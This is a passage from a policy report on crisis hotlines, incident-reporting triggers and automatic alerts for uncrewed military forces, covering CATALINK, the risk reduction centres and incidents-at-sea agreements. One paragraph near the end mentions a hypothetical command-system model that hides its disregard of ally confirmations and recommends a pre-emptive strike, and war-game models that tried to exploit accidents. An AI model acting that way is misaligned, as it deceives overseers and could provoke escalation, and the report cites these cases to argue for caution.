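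Software can now produce a draft translation in seconds. Steins reports that the US centre is working with AI tools to improve translation and monitor threats. A mistranslated word could do a lot of harm in a message about who fired first, and *Last Chance* lists autocorrect-style errors among the things a crisis line has to exclude. The safest arrangement is to send the original text with any machine translation and have a human translator at the receiving end check the passages that a decision depends on.

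Text is the better default for capitals, but voice is better for officers who need to ask quick follow-up questions, as the Indian and Pakistani officers did in 2025. The officers can afterwards confirm in writing what they agreed.

### Knowing that a message is genuine

A familiar voice on an ordinary phone line is weak evidence of who is calling. Pranksters have repeatedly reached national leaders by telephone by posing as other leaders, and in 2022 the Institute for Security and Technology published a database of these hoaxes. Synthetic audio and video make impersonation easier. In March 2022, a fake video showed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender.

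Secret keys are stronger evidence of who sent a message. On the 1963 line, each side encrypted its messages with tapes of random characters that it had delivered to the other side through its embassy. A message that decrypted properly could have come only from somebody holding the matching tape. CATALINK would use the same idea with modern ciphers. Users would exchange keys in person before any crisis, and both ends of a conversation would hold the same key. The designers preferred this to the public-key methods common on the internet, which let strangers communicate securely without meeting, because a large quantum computer might break those methods. The operator would also have to enter a password and plug in a physical security key.

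Governments also have to trust the equipment, and few would accept a sealed box made by a rival. CATALINK's device, the "Puck", is a very simple computer that sends short texts and possibly images or voice. Its designers want its software and its hardware plans, including the processor design, to be open to inspection. Each state could then build its own Pucks in factories it trusts, with whichever cipher it prefers. The core of the operating system would be seL4, a small program with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification.

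All this shows that a message came from the right device. Encryption cannot show that the message is true, even when the right official sent it. The person typing may also be acting under threat, or may belong to one faction of a government that has split during the crisis, so CATALINK includes "distress codes" that an operator can send to warn that the system is no longer safe.

### Backup routes

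After a hijacked aircraft hit the Pentagon on 11 September 2001, the United States raised its forces' alert level, which Russian officers might have taken for preparation to attack. According to Time, the crash had cut normal military communications between the two countries, leaving only the line from the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage had the centre tell Moscow that the alert was a response to the emergency at home and was not aimed at Russia, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*. The centre could still send the message because it was in a different building from the Pentagon and used separate equipment.

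The 1963 designers also wanted a second route. The main telegraph cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier backed it up. A single failure can still disable two routes if they pass through the same building or depend on the same power supply or satellite operator.

CATALINK would go further by using a mesh network, in which devices pass messages to one another. If one relay fails, the message can take another path. Emergency workers used such networks in lower Manhattan after the attacks of 2001, when the ordinary systems had failed. *Last Chance* favours relays on ships because they would face few regulatory obstacles and be the most likely to survive an attack. It also mentions satellites, balloons, drones and low-frequency radio. The 2024 workshop added that relays need to be spread widely and share technical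 standards, or the national parts of the network may be unable to connect.

The network would run all the time, which would let engineers find faults before a crisis. Constant encrypted traffic would also prevent an eavesdropper from telling when two leaders have begun to talk.

Deliberate attack is harder to plan for than accident. Militaries expect to strike an enemy's communications early in a war, including those used for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 comprises the sensors, links and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. *Last Chance* quotes Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, who pointed out in 1987 that the Washington–Moscow hotline could work in a nuclear war only if neither side attacked the other's capital. Engineers can add more routes, but the governments also need to agree which links they will leave alone and tell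 their own targeting staff and cyber units.

CATALINK has not been built. Under the 2020 plan, a prototype Puck was to be ready within a year for $10–12 million, and a working network within two years for another $18–22 million. In May 2025 Steins still described CATALINK as a concept and said the next steps were to design the network and talk with engineers, including Russian and Chinese ones. The total of less than $35 million is small by the standards of military budgets, so the harder task is probably finding governments that want the system.

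### Staff, tests and daily traffic

*Last Chance* compares an emergency network that nobody uses to a fire engine that never leaves the station. CATALINK's designers propose sending a "ping" over the network every day to show that it is working, and holding regular rehearsals with senior decision-makers. The rehearsals matter because skilled operators are of limited help to a minister who has never seen a message arrive on the system.

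Real work has given the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers better practice than rehearsals would. The American centre sent its first message, a required notice of a missile launch, on 6 April 1988, as Newsom (1998) recalls in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres (NRRC) 10th Anniversary*. The Federation of American Scientists describes a secured room on the seventh floor of the State Department, open 24 hours a day. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged 1,800 messages in 1988 under two agreements. By 1997 the centre's traffic had reached 15,000 notifications a year under 20 agreements, or about 41 a day, though this figure includes treaties with many other countries. Operators who handle that much traffic notice quickly if a link fails or a format is confusing.

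Much of the traffic between the US and Russian centres consisted of data and notifications required by New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. Russia stopped sending them, and the United States withheld its own data from March 2023 and its notifications from June, according to a State Department report (2025). These exchanges had already stopped when the treaty expired in February 2026 and the legal duty to make them ended.

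A 1988 agreement still requires each side to notify the other, through the centres, when it launches long-range missiles from land or from submarines. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) requires each to give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers. Neither that agreement nor the one that set up the centres has an expiry date. The American centre also handles messages with other governments. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center Gets Upgrade*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article on the centre's modernisation, reported that there were more than 55 of them. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service found that Russian officials still said they were committed to launch notification and crisis communication. A bill before Congress would give the American centre a firmer basis in law.

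Hours after New START ended, the Pentagon announced that the United States and Russia would restore a high-level military dialogue they had suspended in 2021 (The Moscow Times, *US and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires*, 2026).

If a line's daily traffic comes from one treaty, a quarrel over that treaty can leave the operators with little to do just as relations are getting worse. Drawing the traffic from several modest agreements with no end date is safer. For automated forces, these agreements might cover tests of uncrewed vessels, exercises and changes in patrol areas.

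### When nobody answers

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island with 24 people on board. US diplomats tried for hours to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. In February 2023 a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, then asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart over an established line, but China refused.

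By 2023 the equipment was clearly not the problem. Researchers have suggested several reasons for the refusal, which Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) collect in workshop proceedings on confidence-building measures for AI. Some thought that the Chinese military regards transparency as a disadvantage and suspects that crisis lines make risky American behaviour seem normal. On this view, the safety net of a crisis line encourages the United States to send more ships and aircraft close to China. Another researcher suggested that individual officials do not want to be blamed for a mistake or to bring bad news to the leadership. Officials may also not be allowed to say anything until the leadership has settled on a position, which would fit the long silence in 2001.

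Refusing contact can also be a deliberate message. China's defence ministry said afterwards that shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China also did not follow up a November 2023 meeting on nuclear arms control, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan (Liang 2026, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*).

These causes call for different treatment. An official who fears blame or has no instructions might answer if the rules made answering safer than staying silent. The two governments can agree that a duty officer must acknowledge every message within a few minutes, that failing to do so is a breach of duty, and that certain replies are approved in advance. The officer might be free to say that the message has arrived, that the government is checking the facts, or that it will write again by a stated time. None of these replies admits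 anything or takes a position.

A centralised government delegates very little when it lets an officer send a message whose words its leaders have already chosen. Letting the same officer promise that nearby forces will hold fire would be much harder, because that commits those forces. A state might reserve that reply for a commander or a minister and agree on how quickly one of them must be available. American practice in 2001 offers some support for delegation, since a deputy secretary, not the president, told the centre to write to Moscow.

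In the naval example, such a reply could reach the northern ministry at about minute 40, long before the southern capital reaches a decision. The northern side would then know that its explanation had arrived and that somebody was reading it. It should infer nothing more from the reply, since a government planning to attack could send the same words to gain time.

Acknowledgement rules might have helped with China in 2001, if the problem was that officials had no instructions. They probably would not have helped in 2023, because the ministry had decided to turn down the defence secretary's call. But if both sides had been testing the line every day, the caller would have known that silence was not a technical fault, and could have stopped waiting and tried an ambassador or a third government.

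Routine messages might reduce some of the reluctance over time, but the evidence is mixed. China exchanges launch notifications with Russia under an agreement that Russia's parliament extended to 2030, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement Entered into Force*. Yet it reportedly gave the United States little warning of a submarine missile test in July 2026. China evidently does not object to notification itself, but it notifies the government it is on good terms with, which suggests that regular messages may result from trust as much as they build it. The Soviet–American centres also opened while relations were improving. More encouragingly, Moscow still says it is committed to launch notices after four years of war in Ukraine, so such habits may be easier to keep up in bad times than to start.

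No hotline design can make a government answer when its leaders think they gain more by staying silent. They may want the other side to worry, or may believe that a working hotline favours the stronger navy. A designer can only make refusal visible and slightly more damaging to the government that refuses.

### For and against a hotline for AI

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues wrote up a 2023 workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California hosted the workshop. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society proposed several measures, including crisis hotlines.

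The argument in favour was that AI makes it harder to tell what caused an incident. When a person and a machine reach a decision together, outsiders, and sometimes the people involved, cannot easily separate their contributions. The proceedings illustrate this with Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. The commander of another US ship nearby had correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian, but he kept this to himself because he trusted the cruiser's Aegis combat system more than his own judgement. A government can use a hotline to explain such a chain of events, and to say beforehand which acts it would regard as unacceptable. A hotline would not have saved the aircraft, since the misjudgement arose inside one navy within minutes.

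The balloon incident was the main counterargument. Participants concluded that whether officials pick up the phone depends on their norms, and that a hotline may work only if both sides broadly agree about the dangers of AI and believe that talking reduces them. They also worried that in a world with three major military powers, one could exploit an exchange between the other two, for example by faking an incident and watching how they respond. As a partial remedy, they suggested joint exercises and shared incident records, which could help governments reach a common understanding of the risks before they have to discuss an incident. They also recommended research into how policymakers in different countries see those risks, so that measures give each of them a reason to take part.

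These doubts are reasons to build the habits along with the line. They are weaker reasons to build nothing, since a line costs little and an unanswered call leaves the caller roughly where it would have been without the line. An unanswered call would leave a government worse off if it had taken risks because it counted on the hotline to defuse a crisis, and some Chinese officers apparently expect the United States to behave this way.

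A more practical objection is that a government cannot notify a rival of an AI incident it has not heard about. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model for the channel on AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026. She likes the short, formatted messages because states have to work out procedures and responsibilities before they can fill in a form. But a government that reports a missile launch is reporting its own act, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI models. Some recent hacking incidents became known only because the companies reported them.

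Military systems have a milder version of the same problem. A navy owns its patrol boats, but a contractor may be the only one able to read their software logs. Even with an excellent line to the southern capital, the northern ministry could spend the night trying to reach one of the contractor's engineers. The contractor therefore needs its own duty roster, and its contract should set a deadline for producing an explanation.

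### A checklist for judging a line

Anyone assessing an existing or proposed line can put these questions to the people responsible for it, and should ask to see test records as well as plans.

- Which office answers at each level, and can the officers at the two ends give comparable orders to their forces?
- What may the duty officer send at three in the morning without asking anyone, and have the leaders approved the wording?
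- By when must the receiving side acknowledge a message, and by when must it send a proper answer?
- In the last unannounced test, how long did a question and its answer take? Does this fit the time budget for the incidents the line is supposed to handle?
- Does the line carry real messages every week, and how many of them would continue if the two governments fell out over their main treaty?
- Can an operator understand the most urgent messages without a translator, and does every translation travel with its original?
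- How did the two sides exchange their keys, and how would an operator signal that someone is forcing them to type?
- Is there any single building, cable, power supply or company whose loss would cut both the main route and the backup?
- Have the two sides told their own targeting staff and cyber units to leave the line alone?
- When did a minister or senior commander last take part in a rehearsal?
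- Who obtains the facts from the unit or the contractor, and how long did it take last time?
- Has either side ever refused a call, and what has changed since?

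## Deciding which incidents to report and what to say

Even with a working hotline, a duty officer has to decide whether an incident warrants a message. If the rules leave this open, the officer will ask a superior, who may ask a lawyer, and most of the available time will go to deciding whether to write at all. A trigger, which is a written condition that obliges one side to notify the other once it is met, settles the question in advance. The United States and China have yet to define any triggers for their September 2026 channel.

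### Four kinds of trigger

Drafters can make the duty to report depend on what an incident caused, what kind of system was involved, what was affected, or whether the owner had lost control.

| Trigger | Sample wording | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Any weapon fired, or any collision, near the other side's forces | The clash itself, whatever caused it | Near misses, and cyber intrusions that have done no visible damage yet |
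| System | Any unplanned manoeuvre by an armed uncrewed vessel | Odd behaviour before anyone is hurt | Crewed ships acting on bad software advice, and new systems not on the list |
| Target | Any interference with early-warning radars or their communications | Small acts against the things a rival most fears losing | Serious accidents anywhere else |
| Loss of control | Any armed vehicle that ignores a recall order or leaves its assigned area | A runaway boat before it meets anybody | A machine that follows its rules and still starts a fight |

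In the hypothetical naval encounter, the northern boat's software mistook a turn for an attack and responded as programmed. The boat's owner never lost control of it, so a loss-of-control trigger would have produced no message, but an effect trigger would have applied from the first shot.

Another advantage of effects is that both sides can usually see them. If a boat fires and its owner sends nothing, the other navy knows that the owner has broken the agreement. Only the owner knows whether a boat has ignored a recall order, so a duty to report that depends much more on honesty. It is still worth having, because it is the duty most likely to produce a warning before anyone shoots. The wording needs care, because a duty to report every lost radio link, for example, would apply several times a day. "Out of contact for longer than its mission plan allows" would be better.

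A sensible agreement would mainly require governments to report incidents based on their effects, and would add a short list of protected targets and a narrow clause on loss of control. Some errors would still go unreported. The chatbot mistake that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship fits none of the four sample wordings, and a government would be very unlikely to disclose it voluntarily.

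### What earlier agreements require

American and Soviet negotiators worked out the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) alongside their talks on limiting strategic arms. Each side must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or "other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The owner of the weapon must also try at once to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side must report unidentified objects that its missile warning system detects, and signs of interference with that system or its communications, if these could lead to nuclear war. Both must give advance notice of launches that will send missiles beyond their own territory in the other's direction. The two sides use the hotline for urgent messages.

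The word "unexplained" is the most useful part of this text for automated forces, because it means a government must report an incident before it knows the cause. The condition about the risk of war is weaker, since the government that has to report also judges whether the risk exists. For other unexplained nuclear incidents, the agreement lets either side ask the other for information. A new agreement should include the same provision, because the side that sees a strange manoeuvre often doesn't own the boat.

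The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement mainly governs conduct. It followed incidents in the late 1960s in which US and Soviet ships bumped one another and aircraft made threatening passes. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) lists the main duties, including staying well clear of the other side's ships, not hindering its formations, and keeping surveillance ships at a safe distance. The Federation of American Scientists adds that neither side may simulate attacks on the other's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges. The reporting duties are modest. Each navy generally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, passes on information about incidents through naval attachés, and attends a yearly review. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military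 ships.

This arrangement worked fairly well. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. But Soviet warships were again shouldering American ones aside in the 1980s, according to *Autonomy and International Stability* (CNAS, 2024), by Thomas Shugart, a retired US submarine officer. The US and Russian navies were still holding their annual review in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). Attachés and yearly meetings are too slow for the first 90 minutes of a crisis, so the agreement helps mostly by reducing the number of incidents that have to be explained.

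The *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities*, one of two memoranda the US and Chinese defence ministries signed in 2014, does not require either side to report incidents. One annex covers briefings on policy papers and speeches, and the other covers invitations to watch exercises, which the host should send at least eight weeks ahead. Everything in the memorandum is voluntary, and either side can leave by giving written notice.

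A later annex, reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, covers crisis calls over the two militaries' telephone link. The side proposing a call normally gives 48 hours' notice but can skip this in a crisis. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and the annex sets no shorter limit for a crisis. Either side may propose a substitute if the requested official is unavailable. The proposal has fixed fields for the callers' names and titles, the reason for the call and the preferred time, but none for what has happened or whether it is still going on. If the northern ministry in the naval example requested a call at minute 30, the southern side could wait until the following night to reply and still be within the 24-hour limit.

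The other agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), covers encounters between ships and aircraft and builds on older rules for preventing collisions. A 2015 supplement added an annex on air encounters. The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) quotes the annex as saying that pilots should follow its rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". That wording exempts nearly any intercept a commander has ordered. The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) predicted that incidents would continue because the memorandum left the two countries' basic disagreement untouched, and they did.

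### A collision outside the rules

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted American drone, over the Black Sea. According to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023), the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it several times, and shortly after 7 a.m. one of them hit its propeller. The Americans had to bring the drone down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. Its defence ministry said the drone had entered airspace Russia had restricted for its war in Ukraine and had crashed after "abrupt maneuvering", as JURIST's *US claims military drone downed by Russian fighter over Black Sea* (2023) reports.

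In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024) argues that the fighters' behaviour would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement covers manned military aircraft because its drafters had no reason to consider unmanned ones.

The 2014 encounters memorandum has a similar gap. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, its definition of a military vessel draws partly on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and seems to leave out uncrewed craft. The convention requires a warship to be "manned by a crew" under military discipline. The memorandum also tells commanders not to shine lasers at the other side's personnel, but Shugart found nothing in it about blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link.

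Redefining "warship" to include drones would start a legal dispute. The Chinese think tank SCSPI, in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, objects to the American attempt to give maritime drones warship status, which would make them immune from other states' jurisdiction. Legal scholars have not agreed whether an uncrewed platform is even a vessel, as Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* explains. Negotiators could avoid the dispute with a separate clause that applies the rules of conduct to uncrewed craft without addressing their legal status.

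Rival states can extend incidents-at-sea agreements to remotely operated craft. Norway and Russia did so with their 1990 agreement and also banned harmful uses of lasers, according to High North News' *Norway and Russia Sign Updated Agreement on Security at Sea*. Both countries were increasing their military activity in the region at the time, according to Defense News' *Norway and Russia sharpen transparency pact on warship, aircraft moves* (2021).

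Shugart concedes in his CNAS report that better rules might not have saved the Reaper, because a state that wants to break an agreement can do so. Just Security's *The Russian Intercept of the U.S. Reaper and International Law* infers that the pilots meant to drive the drone off, not bring it down. If so, they harassed it deliberately but hit it by accident. Rules of conduct would have done little to prevent the harassment, but a duty to report any collision would have given both governments a chance to say within minutes that neither wanted the incident to escalate.

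### Rules proposed for uncrewed craft

In a 2021 CNAS study, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They also drew on prize law, the old rules for how warships and privateers operating far from any superior could treat the ships they met. The agreement would regulate how drones behave, because a rival can observe a drone's behaviour but cannot inspect its code. Each side would also share information about deployments in disputed areas, and officers would be able to consult one another, possibly through a hotline for incidents, among other means. Kahn (2023) supports the idea in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, arguing that states have no established procedure for an accident involving an autonomous weapon.

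One of the suggested rules is a "shoot-second" posture, under which autonomous systems fire only if someone has fired on them. If every state adopted it, none of these systems would fire first except by error. In the naval encounter, the rule would have stopped the northern boat from firing in response to a sharp turn. It would not have helped if the boat's sensors had mistaken a flare for gunfire, and once the boat had fired in error, the rule would have allowed both sides to keep firing.

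Horowitz and Scharre wanted rules that leave whoever breaks them worse off. The ban on faking surrender is one example, because an army that fakes surrender teaches its enemy to ignore its real surrenders. They also warned of rules that endanger whoever obeys them. Submarines in the First World War could obey prize law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and their commanders stopped obeying it. A shoot-second rule could fail for the same reason if the first missile is likely to sink the boat.

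Shugart's proposals are narrower and limited to what a rival can check. Another navy can see where a drone is, how it moves, what lights it shows, what it broadcasts and sometimes what weapons it carries, but not whether a person is steering it or what it will do if attacked. This is a reason against making shoot-second a promise between states that distrust each other, since a rival could test it only by shooting. It also affects the wording of reporting triggers, because both sides can usually agree on whether a craft was uncrewed, while a duty to report incidents with "autonomous" craft would lead to arguments that nobody could settle.

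Shugart proposes that the United States, alongside allies, first declare that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed craft. It would then negotiate small amendments with China, followed by a fuller agreement. That agreement would set radio frequencies for crewed ships to contact uncrewed ones, ban the blinding of navigation sensors, and keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft. In a period of tension, either side could also announce areas where its drones would be unarmed.

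The proposal most relevant to a hotline is a signal that a craft has "gone rogue", meaning that its owner no longer controls it. Sending the signal is embarrassing and may encourage the rival to seize the craft, but it also lets the owner inform the rival that the craft is not the start of an attack. The agreement would have to specify what the rival may do next. The 2014 memorandum prohibits boarding or salvaging the other side's vessels without consent, which makes little sense for an armed boat that nobody can stop.

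Shugart expects these measures to matter less in a full crisis, when either side might drop them. Drones may help at that stage, because a government can shoot one down to make a point, and its rival can accept that loss more easily than the death of a crew. An agreement that treated every lost drone as a grave event would remove that advantage.

### Why most alerts would be false

Reporting triggers based on an incident's effects depend on events that somebody can record. Other triggers depend on software to detect which unusual events are also dangerous, and such software produces far more false alarms than its accuracy suggests.

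Suppose a navy's monitoring system logs 10,000 anomalies a year, such as dropped links, strange turns and sensor faults, and one of them is serious. A fleet of 2,000 vehicles with five anomalies each would reach that total, and Founders Pledge quotes a US plan from 2023 to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within two years. If the detector catches 99% of serious events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will very probably flag the serious event, along with about 100 harmless ones. About 99 in 100 of the alerts an officer receives will therefore be false.

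Catching more of the serious events hardly changes this. Even a detector that never missed one would send about 100 false alerts a year, or two a week. The false positive rate matters much more. A rate of 0.1% would produce ten false alerts for each true one, and 0.01% would produce one.

A second check can achieve the same thing if its mistakes are independent of the detector's. If it also wrongly passes 1% of harmless events, it would cut the 100 false alerts to one. It would also add some delay and raise the chance of missing the serious event from 1% to about 2%. An officer looking at a camera image might be independent enough, but a second program using the same radar would not be, because the same clutter could cause both programs to make the same mistake.

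Whether 100 false alerts are too many depends on who receives them. An alert with a 1% chance of being real is worth passing on only if a true warning does about 100 times as much good as a false one does harm. Alerts easily meet that test on the navy's own watch floor, where a false one takes a few minutes of attention. If a rival capital received false alerts twice a week, its officers would learn to ignore the line, and a state planning an attack could take advantage of that. The navy should therefore keep judgements by software internal until a person or an independent sensor has confirmed them. A record that a gun has fired requires no such judgement, so it is the best candidate for sending automatically.

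### Writing the first message

Civilian shipping already has a duty to report early. Under *Protocol I, Provisions Concerning Reports On Incidents Involving Harmful Substances* (1973), the master of a ship that has a pollution accident must report it "without delay and to the fullest extent possible" rather than wait for an inquiry into the cause.

A military message can work the same way if its fields cover only what an officer can know at the time. The table shows five completed fields for the naval encounter, with the first shot at 02:00. The watch officer realizes at 02:05 that the boats are fighting and sends the first message at 02:08.

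| Field | First message, 02:08 | Update, 02:30 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | One of our uncrewed boats has exchanged fire with one of yours at this position. Other boats have joined. | Our boat fired first, at 02:00. Its radar track is attached. |
| Ordered or not | This headquarters gave no order to fire. We do not know yet whether the boat followed its rules. | Nobody ordered the shot. The boat mistook a turn for an attack and acted under rules we had approved. |
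| Still running or not | Four of our boats in the area can still fire. | Three have confirmed that they are holding fire. We cannot reach the fourth. |
| Steps taken | We have told all four to stop firing. | The three are moving north at 10 knots. Our crewed ships are staying in port. |
| Next update | By 02:30, even if we know nothing more. | By 03:00. |

The first message is useful even without an explanation. The southern navy learns that the other side knows about the fight and is trying to stop it, and can check on its own radar whether the northern boats have stopped firing. It also knows when to expect another message, so it need not be alarmed if it has heard nothing more by 02:20.

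"Ordered or not" is the hardest field to fill in honestly. A commander approved the rules that let the boat shoot, so answering "no" could look like a lie later. The form should offer four answers: a person ordered the act; a person had authorised the machine to decide, and it did; the act went beyond anything a person had authorised; or the sender does not know yet, which would be the answer in most first messages.

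Officers should leave out guesses about the cause, because a rival may take a later correction as proof of bad faith, and a ministry that has publicly denied something has little room to accept new findings. After the Black Sea collision, each government quickly and publicly committed itself to an account that contradicted the other's. Two days later, the Americans released edited drone-camera footage of a 42-minute encounter, according to European Security & Defence.

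Lawyers may advise against sending a message, since a government might reasonably fear that admitting "our boat fired first" would make it lose a legal case later. Just Security describes the law on mistaken uses of force as unsettled. When the United States pleaded mistake after shooting down Iran Air 655, few states accepted the argument. The agreement should therefore say that neither side may treat a notification as an admission of legal responsibility, and that both will keep the contents private, as the 2014 notification memorandum already requires.

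### When the message may be a lie

A government that has attacked on purpose could fill in the same form to gain time. Extra time is especially valuable at sea because, as Shugart argues, missile combat favours the side that strikes effectively first.

Suppose southern officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. If an attacker would send the message as readily as an honest government would, receiving it should leave their estimate of an accident at 50%. Now suppose they also see the northern boats turn away, and judge that a government would order this in 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. The odds of an accident are now eight to one, a probability of about 89%. These percentages are invented, and real officials would argue about them, but the example shows that evidence of an accident counts only to the extent that a liar would be unwilling or unable to produce it.

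Several actions pass that test. Withdrawing forces gives up the position from which an attacker would strike next. Sending the boat's logs within half an hour leaves little time to forge them, and the southern navy can compare them with its own radar records. The owner could also let the other side recover the boat, though few navies would hand over their software so readily. The pattern of the incident also matters, since one boat firing at another looks like an error but simultaneous hits on three radar stations do not, whatever explanation the owner gives.

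The sender can make its message less risky to believe by asking for little. The southern side can grant a request such as "Do not widen this" while keeping its ships at full readiness. Agreeing to "Stand your ships down" would expose it if the message were false, and an honest sender has no need to ask for that. With the smaller request, southern officials can refrain from retaliating on the assumption that the accident claim is true, while keeping their defences ready in case it is false.

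A subtler abuse would be to harass a rival with drones for months and blame each incident on the software. Making the owner pay for the damage whatever the cause would make this less attractive. A yearly review like the one under the 1972 agreement would also help, because officers who go through the incidents together will notice when the same fault has occurred three times in the same strait. By then the owner should have fixed the software or withdrawn the drones. If it has done neither, the rival has good reason to disbelieve a fourth report of an accident.

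## What machines can exchange without waiting for people

In the naval encounter, the watch officer sends the first message eight minutes after the first shot, when the neighbouring boats have been fighting for seven and a half minutes. A better form would save little time, because a person still has to notice the fight, understand it and write the message. A provision that lets machines send messages without waiting for a person can get facts or a request to the other side sooner.

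Many writers on military AI call for such exchanges, but few specify them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that states need "AI-compatible communication protocols" before they deploy autonomous weapons, because a government that cannot explain why its weapon failed will struggle to reassure its rival. It does not specify what the protocols would contain. In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) report on a Harvard study group about AI in crisis diplomacy, and their recommendations concern engineering, testing, transparency and legal accountability. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges it somewhat likely that AI-generated disinformation will make crises harder to calm, but adds that AI tools for communication and early warning could reverse this if governments deploy them in time.

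The plans for CATALINK, the proposed crisis network for nuclear-armed states, are far more detailed, but they describe a device that people type on. *Call Me Maybe*, an investigation of hotlines as a cause for philanthropy, found little empirical evidence of how well even ordinary hotlines work. A designer therefore has to borrow from aviation, shipping and missile warning, where machines already exchange urgent facts.

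### A message that software drafts and an officer sends

Under the mildest provision, a person still decides whether to send each message. When a boat's gun fires, software at northern headquarters drafts a message from what the sensors recorded, such as the time, the position and which boats can still shoot. The watch officer corrects the draft, adds whether anyone ordered the shot, and sends it. Both sides use the same codes for the fields, so the message needs no translation. The officer's key shows who sent it, and a log stores both the draft and the final version.

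This might cut the sending time from eight minutes to six. But a hurried officer could then approve a mistaken draft, giving it the officer's authority. The draft should therefore show whether each entry came from a simple sensor or from the software that may have caused the incident.

A language model could write and translate the sentences that the codes do not cover. Most of these would be unusual, and a tired officer is least likely to notice a wrong word in an unusual sentence.

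Giving a model more than clerical work is harder to defend. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* proposes research on simulated negotiations between several parties, and on AI systems as members of international expert communities that help rivals manage conflicting aims. It also makes a good case for caution with a hypothetical nuclear command system that shows its operators logs of confirmations exchanged with an ally, while the model inside it disregards those confirmations and recommends a pre-emptive strike. On a crisis line, a simpler program that the model cannot alter should keep the logs and keys. The models in Payne's war games sometimes tried to exploit an accident instead of admitting it, so an officer should decide what to tell a rival about fault.

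### An alert that goes out by itself

The next step is to send the message without an officer. A switch on the gun triggers a short message with the boat's identity, its position, the time and a code for "weapon fired", and the message appears on both navies' watch floors within seconds. The southern navy most wants to read that the shot was a mistake, but an automatic message can report only the shot because the northern boat's software does not register that it has made a mistake.

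In the naval encounter, the southern boat returns fire after two seconds, so the two navies can agree on who fired first only if their clocks differ by much less than two seconds. Many vehicles get the time from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam, so each boat needs an internal clock that stays accurate for a whole patrol.

Cryptographic keys are harder to protect at sea than in a guarded room, because a rival may capture the boat. Each boat should carry its own key, valid for a single patrol, so that a rival who captures one boat cannot imitate the whole fleet. The equipment should also be expendable. *Last Chance* quotes Eric Grosse, the engineer who designed CATALINK's cryptography, as saying that officials dealing with partners they cannot fully trust sometimes choose obsolete encryption devices, because losing one is not a catastrophe.

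Someone could also record a genuine alert and transmit it again a week later. If the authenticated part of the message includes a serial number and a time, the receiving computer can reject anything old or repeated. CATALINK's receipts are also worth copying. The network would send one only after the recipient's device had decrypted the message. An alert system could add a second receipt when an officer opens the alert, because decryption alone doesn't show that anyone has seen it.

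The same link can make logs more credible. Once a minute, each boat could send the rival a cryptographic fingerprint of its log, a short number that does not reveal the contents but would come out different if anyone altered an entry. If the northern navy later hands over the log to show that its boat misread a turn, the southern navy can recompute the fingerprints and confirm that nobody rewrote the log after the shooting, although it cannot confirm that the boat recorded events accurately.

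The main benefit is that both officers might understand the fight after two minutes. Nobody can withhold the message out of embarrassment or delay it to wait for a lawyer. The main drawback is that every alert reveals a boat's location. A navy preparing for war would switch the system off, and the rival would notice. The agreement should therefore require notice before a planned shutdown. It should also say that the absence of an alert proves nothing, since an attacker may begin by jamming the link.

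### Shared warning data: a centre that never opened

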